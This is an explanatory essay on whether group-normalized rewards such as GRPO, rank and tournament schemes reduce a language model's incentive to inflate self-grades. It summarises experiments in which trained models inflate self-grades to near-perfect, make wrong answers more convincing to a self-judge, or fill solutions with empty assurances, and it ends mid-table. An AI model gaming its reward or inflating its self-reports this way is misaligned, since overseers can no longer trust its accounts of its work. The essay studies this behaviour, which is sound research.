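# Does relative or group-normalized reward weaken the incentive to inflate self-evaluation?

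## What self-evaluation, inflation and relative reward mean

A self-evaluation is an agent's own report of how good its work is, or how likely that work is to be right. Employees write them for appraisals, and forecasters give one each time they put a probability on an event. Language models also produce them, because some training methods require a model to judge its own answers. When this report affects the agent's reward, the agent can gain by reporting too favourably. Inflation is the amount by which the report exceeds the true value. For example, if an agent grades its own summary 0.9 and the summary is worth 0.4, the inflation is 0.5.

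An absolute reward depends only on an agent's own measured result, while a relative reward depends on how that result compares with the results of others in a group. A teacher who marks on a curve uses relative reward, and so does a firm that pays a bonus to its best salesperson.

In a simple example, a language model reads a news article, writes a one-sentence summary, and grades the summary between 0 and 1. The developers use that grade as the reward in training. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, formalize this set-up by treating the model's action as a pair $(y, g)$, where $y$ is the text and $g$ is the grade. The reward is $g$, whatever the true quality of $y$. The model can therefore raise its reward either by writing better summaries and grading them honestly or by writing anything at all and grading it 1. Africa and Ting call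 the second method wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. A plainer name is measurement tampering, which covers any way of raising the measured result by acting on the measurement instead of on the work. The simplest case is inflating a self-grade that is used as the reward, which the models trained by Africa and Ting did.

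### How a reward changes a language model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy: a rule, fixed by the model's parameters, that gives each possible output its probability. For each prompt the training program samples one or more outputs according to those probabilities and attaches a reward to each. It then turns each reward into an advantage, the number that tells the update how strongly to make that output more or less likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the whole family of methods to one line:

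$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the sampled output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $A$ the advantage. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction when $A$ is positive and in the opposite direction when $A$ is negative. The reward affects the parameters only through $A$, so the conversion from reward to advantage matters a lot here.

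Training converts rewards into advantages because a reward means little on its own. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on this kind of training, points out that a reward of 0.7 could be an excellent result on a hard question or a poor one on an easy question. The update needs a baseline to compare it with. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt (64 per question in that paper) and uses their average reward as the baseline. In Verma's example, a model attempts a maths problem four times and scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The average is 0.5, so the two correct attempts get a positive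 advantage and the two wrong ones get a negative advantage. A further rule typically stops a token's probability from moving more than about 20 percent in one round of updates.

The motive for all this was to save memory and steady the training. Any effect on the honesty of self-grades is a by-product.

### Four relative schemes applied to five grades

Suppose the model writes five summaries of one article and grades them 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. Under absolute reward, these grades are the rewards. Relative schemes instead calculate the rewards from how the grades compare with one another.

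The plainest scheme subtracts from each reward the average of the others. With $G$ outputs in the group and $r_i$ the reward of output $i$,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

This is called the leave-one-out baseline, and *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses it in exactly this form. For the best summary, the other four average 0.4625, so its advantage is 0.4375. Mean subtraction instead subtracts the average of the whole group, including the summary's own grade, and gives 0.35. The leave-one-out advantage is always $G/(G-1)$ times the mean-subtracted one, which is 5/4 here. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) explains that a baseline containing the output's own reward depends on that output, which biases the gradient estimate.

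GRPO uses mean subtraction and then adds standard-deviation normalization, which divides by the spread of the rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

The five grades have a mean $\bar r$ of 0.55 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.20, so the best summary gets an advantage of 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75. When all the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set the advantage to zero. They also show that in a group of two, the better output always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.3 or by 0.001. In larger groups, the size of the gaps does matter. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that an output gains probability only if it beats its group's average, however good or bad it is in absolute terms.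 The summary graded 0.50 loses probability in this group but would gain it in a group with an average of 0.40.

A rank scheme throws the gaps away altogether. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the best output an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the rest evenly between them:

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the output's rank, 1 for the best. Their reason is that the models which score open-ended text learn from pairwise comparisons, so the order of their scores deserves more trust than the size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, reach ranks by a different road. They found that a model judge asked for absolute scores squeezed similar answers into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9, where the judge's own noise was about as large as the differences between answers. So they had the judge compare answers in pairs. In the most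 thorough version every answer meets every other, and its score is the share of those contests that it wins.

The last scheme, which gives a single prize to the best and nothing to the rest, is the simplest form of what economists call a tournament. A tournament awards fixed prizes by rank, whereas a piece rate pays in proportion to one's own measured output. The most similar training methods optimize for only the best of several attempts. Takashiro and colleagues start from a signal that credits an output with the amount by which it beats the best of the others, $\max(0,\; r_i - \max_{j\neq i} r_j)$. This signal is 0.30 for the top summary and zero for the other four, before they average it over subsets of the group and centre it. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) instead weights an output in proportion to the chance that all competing samples are strictly worse.

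| Self-grade (absolute reward) | Minus average of the others | GRPO | Rank | Single prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.44 | +1.75 | +2 | 1 |
| 0.60 | +0.06 | +0.25 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.25 | −2 | 0 |

The columns differ most for the middle scores. Under the rank scheme, the step from 0.50 to 0.60 adds as much reward as the step from 0.60 to 0.90, although the second step is three times as large. Under the single prize, the step from 0.50 to 0.60 adds no reward.

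### What the self-evaluation feeds into

In the summary example, the self-grade is the reward, and nobody checks it. Under absolute reward, raising the grade by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.01.

A stated probability is different because it can be checked against what happens. Suppose a model answers a question, states the probability that its answer is right, and is scored once the truth is known. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score for stating one's true belief. One such rule pays $1 - (p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model whose true belief is 0.6 expects 0.76 from saying 0.6, but only 0.67 from saying 0.9. Absolute reward under such a rule already favours honesty, so the concern is that comparing the model with others might weaken that incentive. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) gives some reason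 to take this concern seriously in training, as it reports that GRPO made models overconfident about uncertain outcomes.

A model's claims about its own work can also sway an outside judge. For example, a coding model might end its answer by saying that it tested every function, and the judge, a person or another model, might believe this and give a higher mark. The claim is not part of the reward formula, but the mark is. Tournament methods also allow this kind of influence. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a model judge reads small batches of answers to the same query and picks which ones advance. The judge that Zhang and colleagues use sees each answer together with the reasoning and tool calls behind it, so it can read a confident remark anywhere in that record when it compares answers. Africa and Ting suggest that even a self-grade with no effect on the training reward could later influence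 whether people trust a model or decide to deploy it.

### Two senses of "incentive"

An economist who says that a bonus gives an employee an incentive to exaggerate means that the employee would gain by exaggerating, whether or not the employee does so. The claim assumes an agent that can compare the expected reward of each possible report. In the self-grading case, the highest grade is 1, so reporting 1 always maximizes reward. Africa and Ting prove a result of this kind for an optimal agent.

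Their experiments, however, used REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest methods that follow the update rule above, and it doesn't require the model to calculate what will earn reward. Suppose the model produces two equally good summaries and by chance grades one 0.9 and the other 0.5. The summary graded 0.9 gets the larger advantage. The update makes high grades a little more likely, the next round of samples contains more of them, and the process repeats. Grades drift upward even if nothing in the model represents the fact that grades are rewards.

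These senses of the word do not always apply together. A model that had worked out how its grades would be used might inflate them from the start of training, before any update had rewarded it for doing so. If a policy never samples a grade above 0.6, the update has no high grade to reinforce, even if an agent choosing grades to maximize its reward would gain a lot from one. Verma makes the general point that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

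### Samples from one policy, or separate agents

The word "group" is similarly ambiguous. In GRPO, all five summaries come from one policy, and their advantages are used to update the same parameters. The advantages sum to zero, so a higher advantage for one summary means a lower total for the others. But the summaries have no interests of their own. They are used for one update, and the next group comes from the revised policy. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as an adversarial arena, although all the competing outputs are samples from the same model.

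Five salespeople competing for one bonus are separate agents, as are forecasters in a contest or models from rival companies on a leaderboard. Each keeps its own winnings and remembers the last round. Besides doing better work or reporting it more favourably, each may also improve its standing through sabotage or collusion. Sabotage is a deliberate act that lowers a rival's measured performance. Collusion is coordination among those being evaluated that defeats the comparison between them. A result proved for one kind of group may not hold for the other, and the evidence on relative reward comes from both.

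### Why inflation might cancel out

The intuitive case for relative reward is short. If everyone inflates equally, nobody's standing changes, so nobody gains, and inflation should lose its point.

If the model becomes more generous and adds 0.10 to the grade of each of the five summaries, the grades become 1.00, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. Under absolute reward, every summary gains 0.10. The relative columns of the table do not change, because the average also rises by 0.10, while the spread stays at 0.20 and the order and the winner stay the same. Vojnovic and Yun state the general property for GRPO: adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages.

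This reasoning has a respectable precedent, because the group average is good at cancelling what a group has in common. Every output in a GRPO group answers the same prompt, so, as Verma explains, comparing the outputs removes the prompt's difficulty without anyone having to estimate it. A shared habit of generous grading seems to be another thing the outputs have in common. In the extreme case, where the model gives itself a perfect grade every time, all the advantages are zero and the update reinforces nothing.

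The same argument applies to separate agents, such as employees who appraise themselves. If every employee adds ten points to their self-appraisal and the firm pays bonuses by rank, the same people get the bonuses as before. If exaggerating takes even a little effort or carries even a small risk of exposure, they would all be better off if everyone stopped.

In both versions, all five grades rise by the same amount. The case where only one grade rises requires different algebra.

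## When a model's own grade is its reward

How much a comparison weakens the incentive to inflate grades depends on how strong that incentive is without one. In Africa and Ting's self-grading set-up, no other output competes with the model's, so their proof and experiment both show the incentive without comparison.

### Why a perfect grade pays more than honest work

The proof uses two rewards. The intended reward is the true quality of the work, and the implemented reward is the number used in training. The implemented reward depends only on an observation, such as the grade at the end of an output. A tampering action, written $a_w$, changes that observation directly rather than through the work itself.

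The argument rests on three premises:

- The implemented reward has fixed bounds, 0 and 1.
- A tampering action is available in every situation, and its expected reward is 1.
- Honest work has an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.

Suppose the agent acts repeatedly and gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total expected reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that tampers at every step earns 1 each time, and no strategy can beat that, because no single reward exceeds 1. So

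$$Q^*(s,a_w) = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that works honestly once and then does as well as it can gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later:

$$Q^*(s,a) \le r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

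If honest grades average at most 0.4, the agent loses at least 0.6 in reward for each honest step. This loss doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so it is the same however patient the agent is, because an honest step now doesn't lead to any later reward that a tampering agent couldn't also get.

In the self-grading case, the tampering action is any pair $(y, 1)$, however good or bad the summary $y$ is. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades, which remove the reward for writing good summaries, but it doesn't predict that the model will stop writing them.

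### When the premises fail

The fixed bounds matter least. Without an upper bound there would be no best grade, but a higher grade would still earn more reward than a lower one.

The premise that honest work earns less than tampering fails when the work is already perfect. A model that gets every single-digit sum right can truthfully grade itself 1, so tampering gains it nothing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same limit when training models on their own verdicts about their answers to school maths problems. The share of answers a model passes can exceed the share it gets right by at most the share it gets wrong, so the room for inflation is largest on the tasks it does worst. In one setting, the model got about 21 percent right and the excess reached 73.5 percentage points. In another, where the model could reason step by step, it got 84 percent right and the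 excess was only 8.6 points.

When the grade is part of the model's own output, a perfect grade is always available. This is the premise that developers can most easily remove, and many training set-ups do so by not letting the trained model assign the grade. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), for example, a frozen copy of the initial model marks research plans against written criteria. The trained model can still drift towards text that the frozen copy overrates. In early runs the plans grew much longer, partly because model judges favour length. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on models that simulate the environments in which AI agents act, warns that a model can also learn to raise an outside judge's score by inserting praise of its own output.

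The wording of the judge's prompt can affect whether a model learns to inflate its own grade. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A fixed copy of the model judged the answers under one of four prompts. Under the three less explicit prompts, training eventually found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the self-judged reward diverged from the true reward. Under the most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20 percent, the same as with a formal checker. The judge may still have been exploitable under that prompt, but training didn't find a way to exploit it.

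### The self-grading experiment

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, open models with roughly 8 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, solving single-digit arithmetic problems, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. They used an external measure to score each task. They checked classifications against the correct labels and arithmetic against the exact answers, and they scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

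The experiment had three conditions. In Control, the external score was the reward and the model wrote no grade. In Honest, the model graded its own answer, but the external score was still the reward. In Selfgrade, the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, with the answer first and the grade second, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the grade as the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds over a pool of 100 examples.

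On summarization, Llama's reward in Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Average inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest. On the film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was near zero or negative. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but got 75 percent of the answers right.

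The training method helps explain why Llama's summaries were so poor. The program multiplied the combined log-probabilities of the answer and the grade by the same advantage, so a high grade reinforced whatever text came before it, good or bad.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summarization because the task is ambiguous. A model that expects little from an honest attempt has more to gain from a guaranteed reward. The cap on grades may also explain part of the difference. A grade can't exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.75 can inflate its grade by at most 0.25, while one with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate it by up to 0.95. This makes raw inflation figures hard to compare across tasks.

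### Overconfidence without any reward for it

The 0.55 in the Honest condition is baseline overconfidence, since a higher grade earned no reward there. The reward accounts for only the further 0.37 in Selfgrade, and not all of that came from higher grades. If the summaries in Honest scored about 0.20, as those in Control did, the average grade was about 0.75 in Honest and 0.95 in Selfgrade. The reward would then have raised grades by about 0.20, and worse summaries would account for most of the rest of the 0.37.

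ROUGE probably exaggerates the baseline as well. A competent summary that uses different words from the reference can get a low score, so a self-grade of 0.75 might be fair and still count as inflation. The baseline nearly disappeared on the two tasks with clear right answers, which fits this explanation.

But stronger models are also overconfident, on work that tests can check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

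| Model | Average estimate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Nothing in the experiment rewarded a high estimate, although the models' earlier training may have rewarded confident claims. Favouritism doesn't explain the overestimates either, because they appeared in every pairing. The GPT agent rated its own model's patches 23 points higher than those from other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.

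An overconfident model can still have some idea of how good its work is. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base, without training it for the task, to predict the scores that an outside judge would give its answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Its predictions were often too high but clearly better than chance. The judge's score was among the model's five most likely digits 77 percent of the time, against 50 percent for random guessing. They then alternated between training the model with GRPO, on a reward that combined the quality of the answer with the accuracy of the prediction, and training it directly on the judge's scores. Its predictions improved. The reward gave no credit for high self-scores in themselves, so GRPO created no incentive to inflate them.

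A relative reward scheme can remove at most the inflation that the reward causes. Any test of such a scheme needs a condition like Honest, because without one, baseline overconfidence would look like a failure of the scheme.

### Scoring against the model's own past

Selfgrade's reward was partly relative, because the program subtracted a moving average of past rewards before the update. The average had a smoothing setting of 0.9, which usually means that it keeps 90 percent of its old value each round and takes the other 10 percent from the newest reward.

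Suppose the average of the model's past grades is 0.50. A grade of 0.60 gets an advantage of 0.10, and a grade of 0.70 gets 0.20. Each extra 0.01 of grade still adds 0.01 of advantage, as it would with nothing subtracted. (If the program updates the average before subtracting it, the gain is 0.009.) So the model's grades were already being compared with its past grades, and the model still inflated them.

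The average used as the baseline also rises as the grades inflate. Once it reaches 0.95, an honest grade of 0.40 has an advantage of −0.55, so the update makes honest grades less likely.

### Longer runs and other judges

Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested two fairly small models on three simple tasks, and that writing a high grade is a crude form of tampering. Larger models might not tamper, or might do it more subtly. In their forum post, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they say they don't see a huge danger at present, because developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They worry more about future systems that train continuously without supervision.

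A commenter there noticed that Llama's arithmetic seemed to improve at the end and asked what a longer run would show. The reply was that the rise lay within wide error bands, and that the gradient on the grade would probably vanish once every grade was perfect, though some gradient from the answer might remain. But in this set-up the answer and the grade share one advantage, which is zero when the grade and the moving average are both 1, so neither part gets an update. The model could then recover only if it still gave occasional grades below 1, and gave them mostly to bad answers.

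The commenter also asked whether two models that graded each other would inflate their grades. The author expected they would if the tasks were hard enough. Relevant experiments by Zhou appeared later. In the main one, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question. Zhou had the model answer without step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. Over two iterations, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou used a Llama model as the judge instead, the trained model's acceptance rate still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.40.

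Before training, the model passed 72 percent of its answers, though only 21 percent were right. Training on its own grades widened this gap of about 51 percentage points by about 23 more. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, only three of five runs inflated the grades.

Unlike the models in Selfgrade, Zhou's could get a good verdict only through their answers, and they did so by making errors more convincing. The original judge, frozen before training, accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers at first and 89 percent after one iteration. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related drift in training on self-generated rewards, in which models over-reward their own confident mistakes and then reinforce them.

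Some self-judged training works well, however. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own answers during training as when much larger models judged them. The next experiment suggests that the length of training may matter a lot.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) came closest to testing self-evaluation under group-relative reward. Qwen3-4B-Base solved school maths problems, and the same model, with its current parameters, then answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "yes". For each problem, the program sampled six solutions and subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward, without dividing by the spread. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, about as fast as when the reward was based on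 the true answers.

After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer on 1 percent of problems largely did.

So subtracting a group average does not rule out this kind of inflation. Rentschler and Roberts's experiment does not show whether it slows inflation, because they did not run the same self-judged reward without the subtraction. Their model also could not choose its grade directly. It could raise the grade only through the text of the solution, which may be why the honest phase lasted so long.

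### The condition that nobody ran

Africa and Ting ran no group-normalized or ranked condition, but adding one would take only modest changes to their set-up. For each article, the program would sample perhaps eight pairs of summary and grade. It would calculate advantages using a moving average in one set of runs, and using mean subtraction, GRPO, ranks or a single prize for the top sample in the others. Each scheme would run once with the self-grade as the reward and once with the external score, and the model would write a grade in both runs. The difference in inflation between the two runs would be the part caused by rewarding the self-grade.

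For a fair comparison, every scheme should process the same number of outputs, because groups of eight otherwise supply eight times the data. The grades also need a fine scale. The forum post mentions "perfect 10s", and on a ten-point scale many groups would tie and produce no update, which could be mistaken for a weaker incentive to inflate. Each run should be repeated several times, since Zhou's Gemma results were uneven. A scheme might delay inflation without preventing it, so it would help to record how many rounds the grades take to reach 0.9 as well as their final values. If comparison within a group does weaken the incentive, the reward-driven part should be smaller under the group schemes than under the moving average.

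## What subtracting, dividing and ranking do to the gain from inflation

To find the incentive to inflate, we have to raise one grade and keep the others fixed, because an employee chooses only one self-appraisal and a training update credits each sampled output separately. In the cancelling argument, every grade rises at once, but nobody chooses all the grades in a group.

### Raising one grade

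Suppose an agent's payoff is its own grade minus the average grade of the others, as with the leave-one-out baseline. The agent controls only its own grade, so raising that grade by 0.01 raises its payoff by 0.01, exactly as under absolute reward. Its best choice is therefore to claim a grade of 1, whatever the others do. Even if they have all claimed 1, doing the same keeps it from falling behind.

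This is a relative version of Africa and Ting's dominance argument, in which an honest step earns the agent at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ less reward than a tampering step. Subtracting the others' average takes the same amount from both payoffs, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the scheme subtracts the average of the whole group instead, the agent's own grade pulls that average up slightly, and the minimum difference becomes $(1 - 1/G)(1 - r_{\text{task}})$. With repeated steps, the argument also assumes that the others' later grades don't depend on what this agent does now, which can be false if agents retaliate or keep agreements.

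The comparison does change what the agents can gain together by inflating. Suppose two agents each do work worth 0.6. If both are honest, each gets 0. If only one claims 1, it gets 0.4 and the other gets −0.4. If both claim 1, each gets 0, whereas under absolute reward each would have gained 0.4. Now suppose that lying also carries a small penalty, say 0.05, for the risk of exposure. The agents are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would prefer mutual honesty (0 each) to mutual inflation (−0.05 each), but each does better by claiming 1 whatever the other does.

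When the work is unequal, some agents gain if everyone inflates. If one agent's work is worth 0.8 and the other's 0.4, honest grades lead to rewards of 0.4 and −0.4. If both agents give themselves perfect grades, both rewards are 0, so the weaker agent gains 0.4.

### Mean subtraction in training

In GRPO no agent chooses a grade, and all the outputs come from the same policy. Vojnovic and Yun show why that policy can still gain by inflating. They write the reward part of GRPO's objective as a comparison between an output of the new policy and $G-1$ outputs of the old one, which are already fixed when the program calculates the update.

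Suppose the old policy's grades average 0.60, and a small change to the parameters would raise the average to 0.61. With mean subtraction and a large group, the gain from that change is about 0.01. After the update, the baseline is 0.61, and raising the average to 0.62 gains another 0.01. The grades keep rising even though the advantages in every group sum to zero.

A short calculation gives the exact effect on the update. Let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction that makes output $i$ more likely. Its expected value is zero, because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one and so cannot all rise together. With mean subtraction, the expected contribution of output $i$ is

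$$\mathbb{E}[(r_i - \bar r)\,s_i] = \mathbb{E}[r_i s_i] - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}[r_j s_i] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i]$$

The terms with $j \neq i$ vanish because the program samples the outputs independently, so another output's reward carries no information about $s_i$. The remaining term, $j = i$, is the update under absolute reward multiplied by $1 - 1/G$, which leaves its direction unchanged.

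In a group of 8, mean subtraction therefore weakens both the expected push towards inflation and the expected push towards better summaries by one eighth. Raising the learning rate by about 14 percent undoes both reductions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat the factor as a constant that can be folded into the learning rate. They also note that subtracting a baseline reduces the random variation between updates, the usual reason for doing so. With less noise, the model may learn to inflate more steadily than it would under absolute reward.

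### Dividing by the spread

Suppose a model writes and grades eight summaries that all deserve 0.6. It gives seven of them 0.6 and the eighth 0.7. The group average is 0.6125, so subtracting the mean gives the eighth summary an advantage of 0.0875. If the model gives it 1.0 instead, the average is 0.65 and the advantage is 0.35. Quadrupling the inflation from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore quadruples the advantage.

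Standard-deviation normalization removes this difference. The spread of the grades is 0.033 in the first case and 0.132 in the second, so it also grows by a factor of four. Dividing gives

$$\frac{0.0875}{0.033} \approx \frac{0.35}{0.132} \approx 2.65 = \sqrt{7}$$

The seven honest summaries each get −0.38 in both cases. A claim of 0.601 would get the same 2.65, so the reward no longer depends on the size of the lie.

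Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that $\sqrt{G-1}$ is also the largest possible advantage in a group of $G$. Some programs, such as *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$. The largest possible advantage in a group of 8 is then about 2.47.

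Honest grades usually differ a little, and then the size of the lie matters again. Let $x$ be the amount by which one grade exceeds the average of the others, and let $V$ be the variance of the others' grades. The formula for GRPO's advantage rearranges to

$$A = \frac{x\sqrt{G-1}}{\sqrt{G V + x^2}}$$

$A$ rises with $x$ whenever $V$ is above zero, so the top grade is still the best choice under division too. The table applies the formula to an average-quality summary in a group of 8.

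| Standard deviation of the other seven grades | Advantage from a lie of 0.1 | Advantage from a lie of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 2.16 |

Slightly inflating a grade earns nearly the full advantage when the honest grades are almost equal, and much less when they vary. Small inflation is therefore a greater risk on tasks where the model does about equally well every time than on any others.

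A large lie also shrinks the differences between the honest summaries' advantages. In the middle row, two honest summaries whose grades differ by 0.02 have advantages that differ by about 2.1 if nobody lies, but by only 0.15 if the eighth summary lies by 0.4. Li and colleagues prove that as one reward grows without bound, the differences between the other advantages shrink to zero. Replacing the mean with a baseline that resists outliers, such as the median, does not solve this. If the program measures the spread around the median, the lone inflator in the first example gets $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ and the honest summaries get zero.

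### A self-grade with a small weight

Developers might try to limit the harm by giving the self-grade only a small weight. The reward could be the score from an outside checker plus 0.01 times the self-grade, so inflation can add at most 0.01.

This precaution can fail under division. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) analyses agents that earn a large reward for completing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same task reward and differ only in the bonus. The weight of the bonus then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, and cancels. The same algebra applies to a self-grade. When the checker gives every output in a group the same score, the self-grade determines the whole update, whether its weight is 1 or 0.01.

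The cancellation happens only if the weighted self-grades account for most of the spread in the group and that spread is well above $\epsilon$, the tiny constant that programs add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the software that Wang used, $\epsilon$ is one millionth, so it almost never prevents the cancellation.

The weight keeps its effect if rewards are not divided by their spread. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, describes a group of wrong answers whose rewards differ only because of a length penalty and range from −0.30 to −0.05. Dividing by the spread of about 0.09 gives advantages of about ±1.4, as large as those in a group with both right and wrong answers. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives advantages of about ±0.12, roughly a sixth of the ±0.7 in a mixed group.

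### When several outputs inflate

Suppose the scores of $k$ of the eight summaries are inflated by the same amount and the rest stay at 0.6. Under division, each summary with an inflated score gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The last column below shows mean subtraction for comparison, with scores inflated by 0.4.

| Inflators out of 8 | Inflator, with division | Honest, with division | Gap, with division | Gap, mean subtraction only |
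|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 2.07 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 2.07 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 2.31 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0 | none left | 0 | 0 |

Neither mean subtraction nor division gradually cancels the gap between inflated and honest summaries as more of them are inflated. Under mean subtraction, the gap stays the same as long as at least one summary is honest. Under division, it equals $G/\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, which is at least 2 because $k(G-k)$ is at most $G^2/4$. This gap is smallest when half the group is inflated and widens again after that.

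As inflated grades become more common, the gap shifts from rewarding inflation to punishing honesty. At first, a rare inflated grade gets a large positive advantage, while honest grades lose little. Near the end, inflated grades gain almost nothing, and the last honest grade gets an advantage of −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports the same pattern in ordinary training on right and wrong answers. As accuracy rises, most advantages shrink towards zero, while the few remaining errors get increasingly large negative ones. When the self-grade is the reward, the remaining honest grades are penalized as those errors are.

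### How strong the pressure is

The table describes single groups. Over many groups, the strength of the push also depends on how often the policy inflates.

Let $p$ be the share of outputs that inflate by an amount $d$, and suppose the rest all get the same honest grade. Suppose too that a single parameter controls $p$, namely its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The direction that raises this parameter has the value $1-p$ for an inflated output and $-p$ for an honest one. In a large group with mean subtraction, inflated outputs have an advantage of $d(1-p)$ and honest ones of $-dp$. Multiplying each advantage by its direction and averaging over the outputs gives the expected pressure towards inflating:

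$$p \cdot d(1-p)(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot(-dp)(-p) = p(1-p)\,d$$

Absolute reward gives the same pressure. With division, we divide by the spread of the grades, which is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and get

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d}{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The amount $d$ no longer appears in these formulas. Bay and Yearick derive them for answers that a checker marks right or wrong, and they also apply here because division gives the same result for any two reward levels. Bay and Yearick also give the exact average for small groups, which the next table uses.

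| Share that inflates | Subtraction, lie of 0.1, groups of 8 | Subtraction, lie of 0.4, groups of 8 | Division, any lie, groups of 8 | Division, any lie, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
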